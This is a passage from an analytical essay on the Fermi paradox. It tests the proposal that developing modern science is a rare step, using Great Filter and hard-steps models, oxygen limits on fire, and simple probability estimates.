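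Harry Turtledove's short story "The Road Not Taken" (1985) poses a more radical challenge. In the story, gravity control and faster-than-light travel are simple tricks that most species discover early. The effect behind them has no other uses and leads to no other discoveries, so those species put their energy into conquest and learn little else. One such species, the Roxolani, lands near Los Angeles in 2039 and attacks with gunpowder weapons. Humans, who happened to miss the tricks and developed science instead, defeat them within minutes.

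The Roxolani starship is the extreme case of a technique that people know works without knowing why. Nothing in known physics suggests that such a shortcut exists, but the story supports Webb's claim that technology doesn't guarantee science, and it shows how an early success can remove the motive to inquire. It also contradicts his claim that only science makes a species noticeable. If most species found a drive like this, e would be close to one and somebody should have landed here long ago, which would make the paradox worse. Webb's proposal therefore works only if there is no easy route to the stars.

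### Different sciences and planets without fire

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *The Limits of Science* (1984) that alien science would probably be very unlike ours. What a species investigates depends on its senses, needs and surroundings, so species living under the same laws of nature need not discover the same ones. Creatures in a dark ocean might master the flow of water and never study electromagnetism. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, took the opposite view in 1985. He expected any intelligence to discover certain ideas, such as arithmetic, because they are among the simplest that work.

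Rescher's aliens have science, so they are not evidence for Webb's proposal. They lack a route from science to a transmitter, which makes d the small factor in the formula, not s. Solution 33, in which aliens have a different mathematics, is a special case of this. A species whose inquiry is organised and cumulative but never quantitative would be a borderline case. It would not have modern science by the definition used here, so it would fall under Webb's proposal.

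In other cases, a planet may have too little oxygen for detectable technology. Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, point out that fire needs more oxygen than animals do. In experiments with burning paper, combustion failed below about 16% oxygen, and ignition was unlikely below 18.5% and assured only above 20%. Earth's air now holds 21%. Animals with a basic circulation need only about 2%, and animals the size of the smallest mammals need perhaps 12%. Intelligent toolmakers could therefore evolve on a planet where nothing will burn in the open air. They could not smelt copper, which melts at 1,083°C, or iron, which melts at 1,535°C, and so could not build a radio telescope. Earth itself may have been such a planet between about 200 and 180 million years ago.

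Balbi and Frank consider other sources of heat, including focused starlight, volcanic heat and natural nuclear reactions, but find none as portable or as easy to master as burning wood. Their oxygen threshold is uncertain because it comes largely from paper burning in air at Earth's pressure, whereas smiths used charcoal, and materials that smoulder can keep burning at lower oxygen levels than a flame needs. They offer the limit only as a possible partial solution to the paradox if high oxygen is rare, which nobody yet knows.

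The oxygen limit would lower f_c, as Webb's proposal would, but for a different reason. Lack of fire stops the crafts themselves, which puts these species closer to Solution 69, where tools stop improving. It would probably also stop science, even in a species inclined to experiment, because without furnaces there is no glass for lenses, air pumps or thermometers.

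## The timescale objection and science as a Great Filter step

Webb doubts that a lack of science explains the silence, because humans developed modern science quickly on a cosmic timescale and because a species needs to invent it only once, since the method spreads. He compresses the history of the universe into a single year. On that scale, the 2,000 years between Greek and modern science last less than five seconds, and even 20,000 years would last less than a minute.

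In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point about civilizations that collapse. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a species there could see its civilization collapse a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. But a delay in developing science can be dismissed only if it ends before the species dies out, and Webb assumes it does.

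### Spread and uniformity

Shkurko develops Webb's second reason. He grants that experimental science may need an unusual combination of conditions, so its first appearance may have depended partly on chance, but he argues that copying it is much easier. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed political systems but did equally well in the early years of space exploration, and countries as different as Japan, Sweden, Israel and China now succeed in research. In his view, any society with a minimally efficient economy can sustain scientific institutions.

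These countries adopted modern science after others had shown that it worked, so their success isn't evidence of how often a society would invent it independently. But because science is easy to copy, a whole species can acquire it once its fastest society invents it. If a planet had ten isolated societies, and each would take 3 million years on average to invent science, the first would invent it after 300,000 years on average.

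Rivalry between societies also makes science more likely to arise eventually. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *The Great Filter* (1998) that when imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, European competitors explored instead. A single government ruling a whole species would have no such competitors and could try to suppress inquiry everywhere. Without science, though, it would have to police a whole planet for hundreds of thousands of years with messengers no faster than a horse or a sailing ship.

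An obstacle that explains the Fermi paradox has to stop nearly everyone. Webb raises this problem against Solution 69, in which tools stop improving. About one hominid species in ten was exceptionally inventive, and if the same were true of toolmaking species elsewhere, there would still be plenty of civilizations to find. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) similarly argue that the paradox would hardly change if only 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves. On Webb's optimistic guesses for the other Drake factors, a barrier to science that stopped 99% of intelligent species would still leave 10,000 civilizations transmitting today.

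Cultural explanations are especially vulnerable to this objection. A taste for contemplation or a "holistic" philosophy might hold back one society, or conceivably one species, but there is no obvious reason it would hold back 999,999 species in a million.

### How rare the step would have to be

A simple model shows how slow the step would have to be. Suppose that an intelligent species has the same small chance of developing science in every year of its existence. If r is the rate per year and T is the number of years the species lasts, the share of species that develop science is

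s = 1 − exp(−rT)

A species that never died out would wait 1/r on average. Sandberg and colleagues use a formula of this kind for the origin of life. In the table below, T is one million years, a fairly typical lifetime for a mammal species, and every scientific species is assumed to go on to transmit.

| Average wait for science | Share of species that develop it | Civilizations transmitting now, on Webb's other guesses |
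|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | Practically all | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 years | 96% | 960,000 |
| 100 million years | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 trillion years | One in a million | 1 |

Science would have to take an average of about a trillion years to arise, or some 70 times the age of the universe, for its delay alone to explain the silence. Even an average wait of 100 million years, longer than the time since the dinosaurs died out, would be far too short.

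The rate is unlikely to be constant. Writing, mathematics and glassmaking would presumably raise it, and a rigid social order could lower it. Differences between species matter more. Suppose 999 species in every thousand would need a trillion years on average and the remaining one would need 300,000. Nearly all of the quick species would succeed, so s would be about one in a thousand, which would leave about a thousand civilizations transmitting. The proposal therefore works only if quick species are extraordinarily rare, however slow the others are.

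### The evidence from human timing

We cannot safely infer how long science typically takes to develop from the fact that humans developed it about 300,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared. The problem is observation selection, a bias that arises because only a species that passed every step can ask how likely the steps were. Bostrom compares the hypothesis that intelligent life arises easily with the hypothesis that it arises on only one planet in a million billion. Both predict that anyone who asks will live on a planet where intelligent life arose. Likewise, only a species with science could notice the absence of radio signals, however rare science is.

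Selection also distorts the timing. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the attempt nearly always fails. When it succeeds, the two easiest locks take close to their usual times, but the two hardest take about 14 minutes each, even though one is ten times harder than the other. The attempt would have run out of time if either had taken close to its usual time.

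The same thing happens with a single step. If the average wait is much longer than T, few species succeed, and their successes are spread evenly across T. With T at one million years, 30% of the successful species would have science within 300,000 years. If the average wait were 300,000 years, about 66% would have it by then. The human record is therefore only about twice as likely if the step is easier, which is very weak evidence.

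The result is quite different if we count from the start of farming, roughly 10,000 years before modern science. If the step were very hard, only 1% of the lucky species would succeed within 10,000 years. If the average wait were 10,000 years, 63% would. This favours the easier step by about 60 to one, though that slightly overstates the case because the average wait was chosen to match the human record.

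There is a good case for the later start. Foragers living in small bands, without writing or full-time specialists, had almost no chance of developing modern science, so the years before farming hardly count as attempts. Farming itself looks more like a response to climate than a lucky accident. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that ice-age climates were too dry, too variable and too low in carbon dioxide for farming. That would explain why the separate beginnings of farming came within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age.

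However, if the clock starts with farming, T must be how long farming societies last, and nobody knows whether that is a million years. If something usually ended farming for good after 20,000 years, half of the lucky species that developed science would do so within the first 10,000, and the human timing would again be very weak evidence. A temporary collapse would not shorten T, because the survivors could start farming again.

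### Sagan's asteroids

In his debate with Mayr, Sagan argued that unscientific civilizations would not last. He could imagine civilizations of poets or Bronze Age warriors that never came across Maxwell's equations, but he expected asteroids and comets to destroy them. He put the chance of a civilization-destroying impact on Earth at about one in 2,000 per century. The only protection, he argued, is to track and deflect the objects, which requires radar and radio. He concluded that any long-lived civilization would have the technology to search for alien signals.

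Mayr thought this completely unrealistic, and asked how selection would lead the survivors of earlier impacts to develop electronics. Natural selection builds up an ability when partial versions of it help organisms survive, but a slightly better telescope doesn't protect a species from an asteroid. Impacts can therefore eliminate species that lack radar without leading the survivors to develop it.

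Removing nonscientific species also doesn't make scientific civilizations more common. If one species in a million develops science and impacts destroy all the others, every surviving civilization is scientific, but there are no more of them than before. There may even be fewer, because impacts shorten the time species have to develop science. Sagan's figure means one impact every 200,000 years on average. If each impact were fatal to the species, 40% of species with an average wait of 300,000 years for science would develop it before an impact, compared with 96% of those that have a full million years.

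### Science in the Great Filter

Hanson's "Great Filter" is whatever makes it so improbable that dead matter leads to a civilization spreading through space. His nine steps toward such a civilization are a suitable star system, reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains (step 7), humanity's present state (step 8) and an explosion of colonization. Science belongs between steps 7 and 8, but he does not list it. Hanson did not mean the list to be complete, but science is also missing from his candidates for the most improbable steps, which include the origin of life, sex and language.

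The underlying model comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983 he noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime, although he saw no reason why the time evolution takes should be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually took much less time to evolve, it should have appeared earlier on Earth. If it usually took much more, it would never appear on most planets, and where it did, it would tend to appear late. Carter concluded that evolution had passed one or two hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

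As with the locks, successful hard steps should all take about the same time, however hard they are. From the fossil record, Hanson estimated a typical gap of about 300 million years and inferred that at most one hard step has occurred in the last 100 million. He tentatively suggested that this step was language. Science could be that step instead only if language and human intelligence were fairly easy, because two hard steps would almost never fall so close together. If the average gap is 300 million years, the chance of a gap of 300,000 years or less is about one in a thousand.

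That reasoning assumes that each step has repeated chances to occur for as long as the planet is habitable. Hanson distinguishes such steps from those that must succeed within a short period or fail for good, such as the formation of the right kind of solar system. Steps of this second kind need not follow the same spacing, and science may be more like them. A species has perhaps a million years to develop science, and if it dies out first, another intelligent species has to evolve before there is another chance. The fossil record therefore neither rules out nor supports the idea that science is a large part of the filter.

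The origins of life and of complex cells are better candidates than science. Bostrom looks for steps that happened only once and came long after their prerequisites. Complex cells appeared some 1.8 billion years after simple ones and, as far as anyone knows, only once. Life may have taken several hundred million years to begin. Science also arose only once, but it spread too quickly for another society to develop it independently, and it came at most 300,000 years after its prerequisites. Bostrom regards even the evolution of *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus* as too quick to be a strong candidate.

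The origin of life also leaves far more room for a filter, because nobody knows how it happened. Sandberg and colleagues treat the uncertainty about f_l, the share of suitable planets on which life begins, as spanning 200 orders of magnitude. Published estimates of f_c run only from 0.01 to 1, although Sandberg and colleagues find no clear argument for that range.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. A step may look unique because the evidence of other cases has disappeared, or because the first success shut out later ones. The delays may also reflect the environment. Earth's air has reliably held enough oxygen for humans only during about the last 9% of the planet's history, so humans could not have appeared much earlier, however easily intelligence evolves. Mills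 and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but don't claim to have disproved it.

Two of these explanations fit science well. Its first success prevented later independent ones, and farming may have had to wait for a better climate. Lost evidence is less plausible, at least for humans, because a few thousand years could hardly erase every trace of a society with telescopes and printed books.

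The reassessment therefore helps Webb's proposal but also creates a problem for it. If life, complex cells and intelligence are all probable, the Galaxy should hold many intelligent species, and science is one of the few remaining steps that could have stopped them before they reached our stage. But the reasons for doubting that complex cells were a fluke apply at least as strongly to science. If science is also probable, the filter would either lie ahead of us or not exist. Mills and colleagues note that most SETI researchers don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky.

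### A filter behind us

If science were the main part of the filter, that would be excellent news for humanity, because we have already passed it. Bostrom argues that if the filter lies ahead, almost every civilization at our stage fails before it can colonize space, and we have no reason to expect better luck. He therefore hopes that Mars is sterile. Independent life there would suggest that life begins easily, which would remove one early candidate for the filter and make it more likely that the filter lies ahead. Fossils of complex animals would be worse, because they would remove several candidates.

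None of these discoveries would rule out a filter at science. Even if Mars had fossil vertebrates or stone tools, humans would already have taken the improbable step. Bostrom cautions that a filter behind us would not guarantee our survival, since there could be a second one ahead. Nor is the proposal more likely to be true because it is reassuring. If science follows fairly reliably once a species has farming, as the human timing suggests, any reassurance has to come from earlier steps.

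### Webb's own conclusion

Webb's own answer is that humans are alone. Science is the last of his conditions, which also include a stable planet, complex cells, intelligence, consciousness, toolmaking and language. He thinks that people who expect to find this combination elsewhere are really searching for themselves. To show that a large number of planets guarantees nothing, he cites Graham's number, which is so large that its digits would not fit in the universe. If the odds against intelligent life were that long, even 50 sextillion Earth-like planets would make no difference.

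Shkurko objects that if the odds were that long, humans would not exist either. For exactly one civilization to exist, the probability per planet would have to be close to one divided by the number of planets, and he sees no reason why two unrelated numbers should match so closely. But he counts only the planets in the observable universe. Bostrom notes that the whole universe may be infinite. In that case, intelligent life would arise somewhere however improbable it was, and would usually be alone in its observable universe, so the two numbers would not have to match.

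An empty galaxy doesn't require odds as long as one in Graham's number, either. Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example in which nine factors determine whether a star has a civilization. If each factor is exactly 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and an empty one is almost impossible. But if each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because several factors can easily be low at once. If science were one of the nine factors, the galaxy could be empty even if science took less than a trillion years to develop.
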